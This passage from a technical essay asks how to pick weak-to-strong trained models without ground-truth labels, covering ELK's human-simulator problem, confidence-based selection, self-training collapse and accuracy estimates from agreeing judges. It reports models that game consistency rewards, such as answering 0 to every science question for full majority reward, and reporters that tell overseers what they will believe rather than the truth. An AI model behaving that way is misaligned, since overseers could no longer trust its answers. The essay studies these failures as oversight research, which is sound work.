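The paper also claims that finite data are enough to check the expansion conditions, but the check requires ground-truth labels, because examples must be sorted by their true class and by whether the weak label is correct. It also requires a way to turn a wrongly labelled review into a similar one that the supervisor labels correctly, and the researchers used GPT-4 for this. Finding the set of examples with the worst expansion is intractable, so they estimated it by retraining the student on many samples. They describe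 the check as a test of their assumptions, not as a selection method.

A selector could still follow their suggestion to look for the student that best fits the weak labels while giving the most stable answers to similar inputs. Fit and stability can both be measured without ground truth. But this favours T only if the supervisor's mistakes have correctly labelled neighbours, which the selector would have to assume.

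The theory also has a limit that matters for strong students. Its expansion conditions fail if any student under consideration can reproduce the weak labels exactly. A student that copies the labels gives different answers to neighbouring inputs of the same class when one is labelled correctly and the other wrongly, and the theory relies on answers being stable there.

A student that can copy its supervisor doesn't necessarily do so. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves this for linear classifiers with normally distributed features. The supervisor is barely better than random guessing, and the student can represent it perfectly. The student fits every one of the supervisor's labels in its training set, using the smallest possible weights. With too few of these labels, the student also ends up guessing, but with enough of them, its accuracy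 on new inputs approaches 100 percent.

This works because the feature that determines the true answer is more prominent in the student's representation than in the supervisor's. Keeping the weights small favours prominent features, so the student picks up the weak true signal in the labels and spreads the errors over a huge number of minor features, where they have little effect on its answers to new inputs. The result is consistent with the expectation that a given student would learn to imitate the supervisor if it had unlimited labels, because here the student has more features than training examples.

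This student agrees with 100 percent of its training labels, as S does, yet tracks the truth on new questions. Agreement on the training set is therefore poor evidence of imitation, and the selector should measure agreement on new questions.

### Penalties for complexity and computation

In the diamond example, the direct translator and the human simulator fit correct training labels equally well, so a penalty on complexity would decide between them. Christiano and colleagues give an intuitive reason to expect the penalty to favor the translator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons, while the translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor's computation. If a separate reporter were trained for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room, the translator would need to locate very few concepts, while the simulator might still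 need the whole model of a person.

Their counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator is as complicated as the person it simulates, however large the predictor is. But the translator may become more complicated as the predictor's picture of the world becomes less like the human one. If the predictor represents only atoms or fields, the translator has to build up molecules, solid objects and finally diamonds from them. At some size, translation could take more bits than simulation, and a complexity penalty would then select the human simulator.

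They concede that the physical version of this example isn't very realistic. One could also object that the simulated person would have help from other AI systems, and that more computing power would make that person's understanding more complicated too. The simulator's complexity might keep pace with the translator's. But neither side has measured the lengths of the simulator and the translator in a real network.

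Penalising computation time looks more promising. To answer a question, the simulator must work through a person's whole chain of reasoning, while the translator can look up a result the predictor has already computed. A huge predictor is again a problem, because the translator might have to read very many of its variables. But as the predictor grows, the translator may be able to reuse more of its work, which could preserve the translator's speed advantage.

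The training questions may not require much human reasoning. The simulator's running time would then be small and fixed, and translation would be slower than simulation if the predictor were large enough. Adding very hard problems to the training data, such as encrypted messages, may not help, because both reporters might fail on them. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample less conclusive than the others, and leave open whether a cleverly designed dataset could make translation reliably faster.

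The organisation behind that work later held a contest for better ideas. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and awards of $274,000. Many proposals added a penalty that the human simulator should find hard to avoid:

- One was to penalise a reporter if another model could use its activations to predict what people believe. A simulator could scramble its internal computation so that the other model finds nothing useful.
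- Another was to reward answers that depend on the predictor's internal state, since a simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. But a simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers and choose among the situations a person would consider possible.
- A third was to penalise a reporter for using many of the predictor's activations, on the theory that a simulator needs the whole video. Sometimes, though, fewer activations are enough to work out what a person will believe than to work out what is true.

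The first two counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating. If so, a simulator can add some scrambling or randomness and still be simpler and faster than a translator. If translating is simpler and faster, a plain complexity penalty might already have been enough. These proposals therefore do less than they seem to, because much of their success depends on the same unmeasured comparison between simulating and translating. For a related proposal, which compresses the predictor's state, the Alignment Research Center expects that the best compressor would in practice translate in some places and imitate people in others, much like student M.

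### Separating a person's goals from their errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, raise a more general objection. They consider an observer who knows exactly how a person would act in every situation and wants to infer what the person values. The observer has to split the behaviour into a *reward function* (what the person wants) and a *planner* (how the person turns wants into actions, biases included). Several splits always fit. For a rater who usually favours the more accurate of two replies but is misled by length, they include these:

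| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|
| Accurate replies | Sensibly, with a bias towards length |
| Inaccurate replies | By the same method, aimed at the opposite of what the rater wants |
| Exactly the replies the rater picks | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By fixed habits that happen to produce these ratings |

All four predict the same ratings for every pair of replies, so no further ratings would distinguish between them, as in the two-world argument. The paper's main result is that choosing the simplest split, though the natural response, does not solve this problem.

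The argument compares the splits by description length. Any split that predicts the ratings can serve as a program for producing them. Adding one short instruction, that the rater wants whatever the program outputs, turns it into the third split. The third split is therefore never much longer than the shortest one. The second split is only slightly longer than the first, because it reverses the sign of both parts.

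The description of student S above has the same ambiguity. Its t + 50 bits contain T's rule and a rule about long questions. The shortest description of the weak labels may well include the truth, but the selector can't use simplicity to determine whether the length rule is part of the task or part of the supervisor's error.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the sensible split is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the exact strength of every bias. They call this a conjecture and support it with mostly qualitative arguments. Description length also depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the sensible split is the shortest. Pretraining might have a similar effect by giving the student a short way to refer to accuracy. But the third split could use the same reference to describe the ratings, so it would remain about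 as short as the sensible one.

The argument is compatible with Occam's razor working well in physics, where similar reasoning would allow degenerate splits of the universe's history into laws and initial conditions. Physicists mainly need correct predictions, and splits that predict the same observations are equally good for that purpose. Here every split predicts the same ratings, but the selector must also identify which part of the prediction to keep.

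People do infer each other's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what humans tend to want and what counts as a mistake. One such assumption for the selector is that the supervisor is right more often than wrong. This rules out the reversed split but not the split in which the supervisor is always right.

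### What greater capability changes

A more capable student can probably describe both the truth and the supervisor's mistakes in fewer bits, which makes T and S, respectively, easier to learn. If training found the shortest account of the weak labels, only the shorter description of the mistakes would affect whether the student learned T or S. The stronger student would imitate the supervisor whenever its rule for the mistakes was shorter than a list of them.

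The measurements so far don't fit that prediction well. Burns and colleagues' larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, though accuracy often rose and then fell during training when the student was much larger than its supervisor. Both results would make sense if large students learn the truth first, because they can already represent it easily, and learn the supervisor's mistakes later. If so, simplicity predicts the order in which a student learns things better than it predicts what the student will have learned by the end of training. This is a reason for the selector to prefer earlier checkpoints, but it doesn't provide a way to decide how early without ground truth.

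Size is also a poor guide to which model is stronger. Charikar and colleagues used a two-layer network as supervisor and an eight-layer network as student. When both had pretrained on ten tasks with 2,000 examples each, the student improved on the supervisor by about the size of the misfit. When they had pretrained on five tasks with 250 examples each, the smaller network had learned the better representation, and the misfit measured how much worse the student was. The same happened when the researchers swapped the two roles. A selector who treated disagreement as improvement would have been wrong in these cases and could not have discovered the error from the unlabelled data.

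Supervisor quality still matters when the student stays the same. In one of the molecular datasets, Charikar and colleagues found that the student's error was about 3.4 with the two narrowest supervisors and between 1.4 and 1.9 with the six wider ones. This suggests that a strong pretrained student cannot make up for every weakness in its labels, though it doesn't show how much of the extra error came from imitation.

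Human supervisors are a harder case than the small models in these experiments. A student pretrained on human writing may need very few bits to predict common human misjudgements, but many more to predict the truth on tasks beyond human ability. The assumption that truth is simpler is therefore weakest on those tasks, where a selector would need it most.

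## Choosing the more confident student

A selector could also prefer the student that is most confident in its answers. This assumes that a student is more confident when it answers from its own knowledge than when it copies the supervisor. The assumption is plausible because pretraining provides much more evidence about the truth than the weak labels provide about the supervisor's mistakes. But a student can also become very confident in mistakes that follow a simple rule, such as being wrong on every long question.

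### Two meanings of confidence

A student's output probability may be its confidence that an answer is true, or its confidence that the supervisor would give that answer. Training on weak labels rewards the second. Suppose the supervisor answers "yes" to a certain kind of question with probability w, and the student gives "yes" a probability of f. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for such tasks, the student's average loss is

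$$-w\log f-(1-w)\log(1-f),$$

which is lowest when f = w. If the right answer is always "yes" and the supervisor misses it at random 30 percent of the time, a student that is certain of the right answer still minimises its loss by outputting 0.7. A student that is only 70 percent sure of the truth might output 0.7 as well, and the selector can't tell from the number which student produced it.

Here are two sets of confidences that T (truth-tracking) and S (imitating) might have on the 1,000 questions:

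| | On the 800 | On the 200 longest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, in both cases | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| S, first case | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| S, second case | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Mean confidence picks S in the first case and T in the second, although neither student's answers change. The second case isn't a success for the method either, because in World B, where the supervisor is always right, the confidences would be the same and the selector would wrongly pick T.

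Checking confidence against the weak labels would make matters worse. In the first case, S is 99 percent sure and matches all the labels, so it looks almost perfectly calibrated. T is 70 percent sure of its answers to the long questions and matches none of the labels there.

Mean confidence also depends on the *temperature*, a setting unrelated to knowledge. A model divides its internal scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a lower temperature makes it more confident in the same answers. Cutting T's temperature to a quarter would raise its mean confidence from 0.90 to about 0.993, ahead of S in both cases. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) reports that training can have a similar effect. When a model repeatedly learned from its own answers to 3,000 questions, its temperature changed far more than its knowledge. Choosing the training data by the model's own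 confidence made it more overconfident, though this test used only one random seed.

Confidence can still be informative, as Garg and colleagues found, but they had correct labels from another setting to help them interpret it.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

Burns and colleagues used confidence to train students instead of choosing among them. Their *auxiliary confidence loss*, from 2023, was meant to let a student disagree with its supervisor:

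$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f,f_w)+\alpha\,\text{CE}(f,\hat f).$$

CE is the cross-entropy between two predictions, f is the student's probability of "yes", and f_w is the supervisor's. The first term is ordinary training on the weak labels. The second term rewards the student for becoming more confident in what it already predicts, because f̂ is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students.

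The researchers set the rounding threshold so that exactly half the predictions in each batch became "yes", because they had balanced their tasks that way. The loss therefore depends on an assumption about how many answers should be "yes". They report negative results with confidence losses when the data were highly unbalanced, as data on rare code flaws would be.

Together, the two terms are equivalent to training towards a single target, (1 − α)f_w + αf̂. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 and the student's rounded prediction is "yes". The target is 0.1 at the start of training, 0.55 when α reaches 0.5, and 0.775 when α reaches 0.75. Once α is above one half, the target favours the student's answer however sure the supervisor is. For the largest students, α passes one half about 13 percent of the way through training, so the loss should tend to preserve the student's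 answers from that point. This may be why the loss works, since students often seem to learn to answer correctly before they learn the supervisor's mistakes.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent, and students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The loss also made the choice of checkpoint less important. At large capability gaps, using ground truth instead of weak labels to decide when to stop training added about 15 points of PGR under plain training, but only about 5 with the loss.

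The gains depended on the setting. The loss did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, and it sometimes hurt performance when student and supervisor were close in size. When the researchers wrote the supervisor's label into the prompt, average PGR with the loss was only 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. The loss also makes confidence a worse guide for a selector, because it makes students surer of both their wrong and right answers.

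### Later results and selective training

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) tested the confidence loss again on three yes/no datasets, alongside their own method. The student was Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The table gives PGR in percent.

| Supervisor | Dataset | Plain training | Confidence loss | Selective training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
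| GPT-2 | SciQ (science) | 46.0 | 61.0 | 64.8 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ (reading) | 3.9 | −10.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA (common sense) | 21.4 | 27.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 44.8 | 59.4 | 70.8 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 17.6 | 32.9 | 40.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21.2 | 20.9 | 44.6 |

The confidence loss helped in four of the six settings, but never by as much as in the best 2023 result. On BoolQ with GPT-2 as supervisor, it produced a student less accurate than the supervisor, even though this setting had one of the larger capability gaps, where the loss should have helped most.

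Selective training uses weak labels only where the student seems to need them. The student first answers questions from another dataset, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong. They then train a classifier to predict from a question whether the student can answer it correctly. On the new task, the student learns from its own answer if the classifier's score is above 0.8. Otherwise it learns from the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

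The classifier learned from ground truth, so its score expresses confidence in the first sense, that the answer is true. Selective training therefore needs labels, even though it uses no correct answers from the new task. The method also depends on the signs of knowing an answer being the same on the new task as on the one the classifier learned from.

That assumption held on some tasks and failed on others. The main classifier, trained on science exam questions from ARC, had an AUROC of 0.89 on SciQ, close to the 0.92 of a classifier trained on SciQ itself. On GSM8K, whose mathematics problems were much harder for the student, its AUROC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. Lang, Huang and Li consider the overall generalisation decent, but a selector would need the classifier most on hard, unfamiliar tasks.

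Part of the benefit may also come from training on more correct answers. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, the researchers trained the classifier without using it to select labels. This still produced about a third to three quarters of the accuracy gain over plain training.

### Training on a model's own answers

Other researchers have removed the supervisor and rewarded a model for its own confidence or for agreement among its answers. In the most common version, the model answers each question several times, and every answer that matches the most frequent one earns a reward. This optimizes for confidence much more strongly than choosing among a few students does, so it is a good test of how far confidence can be trusted.

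Selecting for confidence works surprisingly well at first. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that models initially perform about as well as those trained on correct answers, but then risk collapse as they learn to be consistent instead of correct. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same pattern with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and about 17,000 mathematics problems. Training on majority votes initially matched or beat training on correct answers on three benchmarks, but later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

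He and colleagues explain both phases by which answers the model found most probable before training. They prove that if the most common answer stays the same and training keeps making it more probable, its probability approaches 1. Training therefore helps when that answer is right and hurts when it is wrong. In a related experiment, they rewarded confidence on 25 problems, one at a time. Training changed whether the model's main answer was correct on only 3 problems, and on the other 22 it only raised the model's confidence. The timing of collapse also depended on the starting model.

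But the starting model's correctness can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment by He and colleagues, almost all of the majority answers to 32 training problems were wrong, yet training on them improved performance on other problems. Training did not collapse with 128 problems or fewer, but consistently collapsed with 512 or more. The researchers suspect that training on a small set changes the model only locally.

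*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a different explanation. Each training step combines many questions, and less than 1 percent of the change in the model's answer to a question comes from that question itself. A wrong majority vote therefore does little damage unless the errors on many questions push the model in the same direction.

They tested this by corrupting the rewards and comparing the resulting update with the correct one. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. When about 20 percent of the rewards were wrong at random, the estimated cosine was still about 1. When a rule based on response length determined which 20 percent were wrong, it fell to 0.29. At 31 percent it was negative, so the update pointed partly away from the correct one. The cosine for majority voting was 0.997, because the model's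 mistakes had little in common.

This explains how a model can correct answers that it initially got wrong. On 66 hard test problems, the model's majority answer was wrong at first. After 20 steps of training on other problems, it was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as chance variation would produce. Training on correct answers still worked better, raising majority accuracy on a set of 500 problems from 74.7 to 84.5 percent, compared with 77.2 percent for training on majority votes. These were short runs, and Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail on widely shared misconceptions. The supervisor's errors on long questions are similar to such misconceptions because they all follow one rule.

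*The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park et al., 2026) also shows a role for chance. When two answers start out almost equally common, random variation in the first few samples can decide which one wins. In one simulated example, the answer that started in second place won 30 percent of the time. So the starting model determines much of what gets reinforced, but two runs from the same starting model can end up with equal confidence in opposite answers.

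### Which failures a selector would notice

A selector can catch some failures by reading a sample of the outputs, without knowing the correct answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that learned to answer 0 to science questions regardless of their content, which earned it the full majority reward, though the correct answers still appeared in its reasoning. He et al. found that rewarding the probability of a whole response made responses too short, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word led to repetitive text.

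A changing vote can also be a warning sign. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method that tries to detect when correct answers are disappearing from the votes and intervene before a wrong majority becomes established. The method can reduce the damage, but the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

He et al. propose another indicator, the number of steps before a model collapses. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary training on correct answers. The measure depends on ground truth, although they describe it as needing none. They define collapse as the point where reward accuracy falls below 1 percent, and they calculate reward accuracy by comparing rewards with the correct ones. Anyone choosing a student without labels would have to find a substitute for reward accuracy.

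Rising agreement does not show that training is failing, because it also occurs when training goes well. Wilson and colleagues found that the majority reward rose almost as fast in a model trained on correct answers as in one trained to maximise that reward. Even experimenters with ground truth can miss a failure if they look only at averages. Suppose a model gives ten wrong answers to a question and three of them match. The three earn a reward they shouldn't, but the other seven rightly earn nothing, so the reward is 70 percent accurate even though every answer is wrong. *TRUER* (2026) examines one run in which rewards for wrong answers made up 82 percent of the reward errors by the end of training, while overall reward accuracy stayed high.

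A stable wrong answer looks just like a right one, because the model gives either nearly every time and with high confidence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. Training longer doesn't help. Hwang and colleagues counted a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95 percent, and in the runs they continued for 300 steps, none of 1,792 decided questions later changed its winning answer. Training again with different random seeds would expose some of the answers that won by chance, because the runs would disagree. It would probably not expose a mistake that the model strongly preferred from the start, or one that every run learned from the same supervisor.

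## Comparing several independent supervisors

Students that learned from one supervisor may all repeat its mistakes, but a second supervisor may make different ones. If the supervisors' errors are unrelated, a selector can work out how accurate each supervisor is from how often they agree, without ground-truth labels. This is the best-understood case of inferring accuracy from agreement. However, the assumption that errors are unrelated fails when a student learns from a supervisor, and it often fails for separately trained language models too.

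### What independence means

A *judge* here is any supervisor or student that answers the questions. Two judges are *conditionally independent* if, given the right answer to a question, an error by one doesn't change the probability that the other errs. Two such judges with 80 percent accuracy are both right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of yes/no questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent, so they agree on 68 percent. This is more than the 50 percent expected from coin flips because both judges are usually right.

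One independent supervisor is enough to rank students. Suppose a second supervisor, whose labels no student has seen, is right on 70 percent of both long and short questions. Student T is always right, so it agrees with this supervisor on 70 percent of questions. Student S is right on 80 percent, so it agrees on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 percent, and the selector would correctly choose T.

In World B, where the first supervisor is always right, the same answers would mean that the second supervisor was right on 70 percent of the short questions and only 30 percent of the long ones. Its mistakes would then overlap heavily with T's. The selector rejects World B because this overlap would violate independence.

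The second supervisor doesn't have to be fully independent of the first to help choose between T and S. The two students differ only on the 200 long questions, so the second supervisor just has to be right on more than half of those. But if long questions mislead both supervisors, comparing the students with the second one will favour S, and the selector won't be able to tell.

### Recovering accuracy from three judges

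Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, say that Dawid and Skene (1979) were perhaps the first to state this problem. Dawid and Skene's method guesses the correct answers, estimates each judge's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats. It can settle on a solution that is only locally optimal.

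In a simple case, a formula gives the accuracies directly. Assume that "yes" is correct for half the questions and that each judge errs equally often on both kinds. Code every answer as +1 or −1. A judge with accuracy a then has

$$b = 2a - 1,$$

which is the average of the judge's answer multiplied by the correct one. Let M₁₂ be the average product of the answers of judges 1 and 2, which the selector can calculate as twice their agreement rate minus 1. Multiplying both judges' answers by the correct answer leaves their product unchanged, because the correct answer squared is 1. If the judges' errors are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, so

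$$M_{12}=b_1b_2,\qquad M_{13}=b_1b_3,\qquad M_{23}=b_2b_3,$$

$$b_1^2=\frac{M_{12}M_{13}}{M_{23}}.$$

Suppose the judges are 80, 70 and 90 percent accurate, so their b values are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. The selector is not given these numbers, but measures that judges 1 and 2 agree on 62 percent of questions, 1 and 3 on 74 percent, and 2 and 3 on 66 percent. This gives M₁₂ = 0.24, M₁₃ = 0.48 and M₂₃ = 0.32. Then b₁² = 0.24 × 0.48 / 0.32 = 0.36, so b₁ = 0.6 and judge 1's accuracy is 80 percent.

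The selector can also rule out the answer key on which judge 1 is always right. On that key, judges 2 and 3 would be 62 and 74 percent accurate. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 56 percent of questions, but they actually agree on 66 percent.

The square root could also be −0.6. Judges with accuracies of 20, 30 and 10 percent would agree just as often, because changing the sign of every judge's b leaves all the products the same. Jaffe and colleagues resolve this by assuming that more than half of the judges are better than chance, which is usually a mild assumption about how the judges were selected.

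Jaffe and colleagues extend the idea to judges who err more often on one answer than the other, and to questions where "yes" and "no" are not equally common. The error in their estimates halves each time the number of questions quadruples. On real data, where independence did not hold exactly, their method of combining judges was still competitive with other methods.

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) adds logical constraints. For example, if one classifier labels a phrase a city and another labels it an animal, at least one must be wrong. Such constraints can sometimes also determine the sign, because reversing every answer may violate them. On four real datasets, the estimated accuracies were within a few percent of the true ones. This suggests that agreement can work in practice, although the constraints, like other consistency checks, miss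 consistent mistakes.

### When one judge has learned from another

Now let judge 1 be a supervisor with 80 percent accuracy and judge 2 a student that nearly copies it. The student is also 80 percent accurate and agrees with the supervisor on 95 percent of questions. Judge 3 is independent of both and 70 percent accurate. Then M₁₂ = 0.9 and the other two averages are 0.24. The formula gives

$$b_1^2=\frac{0.9\times0.24}{0.24}=0.9,\qquad b_3^2=\frac{0.24\times0.24}{0.9}=0.064.$$

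The estimated accuracies are about 97 percent for the supervisor and its near-copy and 63 percent for the independent judge. The formula counts agreement between the first two as evidence that both are right, though much of that agreement comes from shared mistakes. Both are wrong on 17.5 percent of questions, compared with 4 percent if their errors were independent.

Like student M, any student that learns some of its supervisor's errors violates the assumption to some degree. Using several students as judges doesn't help if they all learned from the same supervisor. Suppose a supervisor is 80 percent accurate, and three students copy it with occasional random slips, matching its answers on 95, 90 and 85 percent of questions. Because the slips are independent, the formula recovers those three percentages, which measure how well each student matches the supervisor instead of the truth.

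| Judges | True accuracies | Formula's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent judges | 80%, 70%, 90% | 80%, 70%, 90% |
| Supervisor, near-copy, independent judge | 80%, 80%, 70% | 97%, 97%, 63% |
| Three noisy copies of one supervisor | 77%, 74%, 71% | 95%, 90%, 85% |

Three judges give three agreement rates for three unknown accuracies, so the selector has no data left to test the independence assumption. A fourth judge makes a test possible, because independence then requires M₁₂M₃₄ = M₁₃M₂₄. This test would expose the near-copy if the fourth judge were a second independent one, but a fourth noisy copy of the same supervisor would pass it and leave the selector's conclusion unchanged.

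In *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021) prove that dependence between judges causes an error that no amount of unlabelled data removes. They reduce this error by estimating each judge's accuracy with many different pairs of other judges and taking the median. If only two of ten judges are linked, 8 of the 36 pairs available for estimating one linked judge's accuracy include the other, so the median comes from a pair that doesn't. In a case study on real data, this raised the F1 score, a combined measure of false alarms and misses, from 64.8 to 68.1, compared with 71.8 for an equal amount of correctly labelled data. The method depends on linked pairs being rare, which they are not if all the judges share a misconception.

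### How often language models share mistakes

Judges can make the same mistakes without learning from each other, because some questions are harder than others. If two judges are each 95 percent accurate on an easy half of the questions and 65 percent on a hard half, both average 80 percent. Even if their errors are independent within each half, both are wrong on 6.25 percent of questions, rather than the 4 percent expected if their errors were independent across all questions. Someone choosing models from different companies as judges might hope that their errors overlap little more than this.

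Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. On average, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, where 0 would mean no linear association. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

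$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.18.$$

Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this number above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time instead of the expected 0.02 percent. The majority vote was 72 percent accurate, compared with about 94 percent in a simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns. The simulation accounted for difficulty by grouping items by how much people disagreed about them, but difficulty explained only 6.8 percent of the shortfall.

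Choosing models from different developers helped very little. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers, and pairs from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than the rest. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. On the items that every model got wrong, about half of the errors came from seeing contradictions that weren't there. A student could learn this pattern, and a panel of these judges would then mark the student's answers as correct.

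The Dawid–Skene method, which assumes independent errors, was 70.7 percent accurate on the main task, worse than a simple majority vote. On a task with two possible answers, it was slightly better than the vote, at 89.5 percent against 88.7. The best single model beat both methods on that task, but identifying it required the correct answers.

Kohli treats majority opinions as correct, though the majority may not be right on ambiguous items. But the effective number of votes was only 2.67 even on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed. It was 1.99 in a separate test with fixed correct answers, in which models chose the better of two replies. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the sentence tasks, assuming the people are interchangeable. Human supervisors may therefore judge more independently than models, though ten people still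 provide far fewer than ten independent votes.

Correlation of this size would seriously distort the three-judge formula's estimates. For three yes/no judges with 80 percent accuracy and an error correlation of 0.4, the formula would estimate each judge's accuracy at 89 percent. It can also rank judges wrongly, even when every pair of judges has the same error correlation. For judges with accuracies of 90, 85 and 70 percent and the same correlation of 0.4, it would give the 85 percent judge a very slightly higher estimate than the 90 percent one.

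Supervisors may make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more often models gave the same answers than would be expected by chance, given their accuracies. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when comparing only models from different developers with similar accuracy. In another experiment, nine models judged the answers of 39 others and gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama scored 51 percent and the smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent.

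Goel and colleagues also repeated weak-to-strong training with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. Students improved more when they were less similar to their supervisor before training. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the accuracy gap between student and supervisor. A selector might therefore look for a supervisor whose mistakes differ from the student's. But calculating similarity this way requires labels, because the measure uses each model's average probability for the correct answer. The selector could measure raw agreement without labels, but would not know how much of it came from both models being right.

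### Independence for supervisors and their students

Even supervisors with unrelated errors may not give a selector what is needed to choose a student. Li and Cai consider numerical predictions in which each supervisor's prediction is some multiple of the truth plus a leftover error:

$$g_j=a_jf+\varepsilon_j.$$

Their condition is that one supervisor's leftover error is uncorrelated with the predictions of students trained by the other supervisors. The usual assumption, that the supervisors' errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the truth, does not guarantee this. Two supervisors' errors might overlap in one part of their predictions and cancel out in another, and a student might learn only the first part.

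If the condition holds, the average product of supervisor j's predictions and student k's is

$$\overline{g_js_k}=a_j\,\overline{fs_k}\qquad(j\ne k).$$

The selector can measure the left side. Comparing two supervisors with the same student gives the ratio of their multiples. With three or more supervisors, the selector can work out how strongly each student's predictions agree with the truth relative to the other students' predictions. The overall scale remains unknown, because doubling every aⱼ and halving every product with the truth would leave the left side unchanged.

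Which student is better can depend on that number. Suppose two students' predictions have average squares of 5 and 2, and their average products with the truth are in the ratio 2 to 1. If the products are 4 and 2, the first student's error minus the second's is 5 − 2 − 2(4 − 2) = −1, so the first student is better. If they are 2 and 1, the difference is 5 − 2 − 2(2 − 1) = +1, so the second is better. Yes/no questions avoid this problem because the truth is always +1 or −1, which fixes the scale and leaves only the sign unknown.

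Li and Cai reduce the choice among any number of students to one unknown, which improves on having no assumption. But the selector still cannot determine whether a student is better than its own supervisor, or check the condition with unlabelled data.

### Peer prediction

The methods so far estimate accuracy from answers that judges have already given. Economists developed *peer prediction* to reward people for honest answers when nobody can check the answers. The method scores each person's answer by how well it predicts someone else's.

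Suppose 20 percent of submitted papers are good, and reviewers like 80 percent of good papers and 20 percent of bad ones. Before reading a paper, a reviewer should think there is a 32 percent chance that a colleague will like it. After liking it, the reviewer should raise this to 50 percent, and after disliking it, lower it to about 24 percent. The scorer converts each report into the matching prediction and pays the reviewer by a rule that rewards accurate probabilities. A reviewer who liked the paper does best by saying so, if the colleague is honest too.

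*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that this relies on everyone starting with the same beliefs, and that honesty does not always earn the highest score. According to *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016), when the scorer does not know those starting beliefs, honesty can never score strictly higher on average than certain schemes in which everyone relabels their answers, for instance by swapping "yes" and "no", so the sign problem arises here too.

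*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a simpler failure. If the peer's report is statistically independent of what the reporter observed, always giving the same answer earns at least as high a reward as honesty. The paper reports that an AI-assisted research process proposed a grading scheme with this flaw, which the process's own reviewer step rejected.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models. A third model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing another's. The second participant's score is

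$$\log P(\text{first answer}\mid\text{second answer})-\log P(\text{first answer}).$$

If seeing the second answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is log 2.5, or about 0.92. Qiu and colleagues prove that, when all participants and experts share the same starting beliefs, honest reporting is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium yields a higher score. This does not guarantee true answers, because "honest" here means reporting one's own answer, and a model that repeats a misconception it sincerely holds is still honest.

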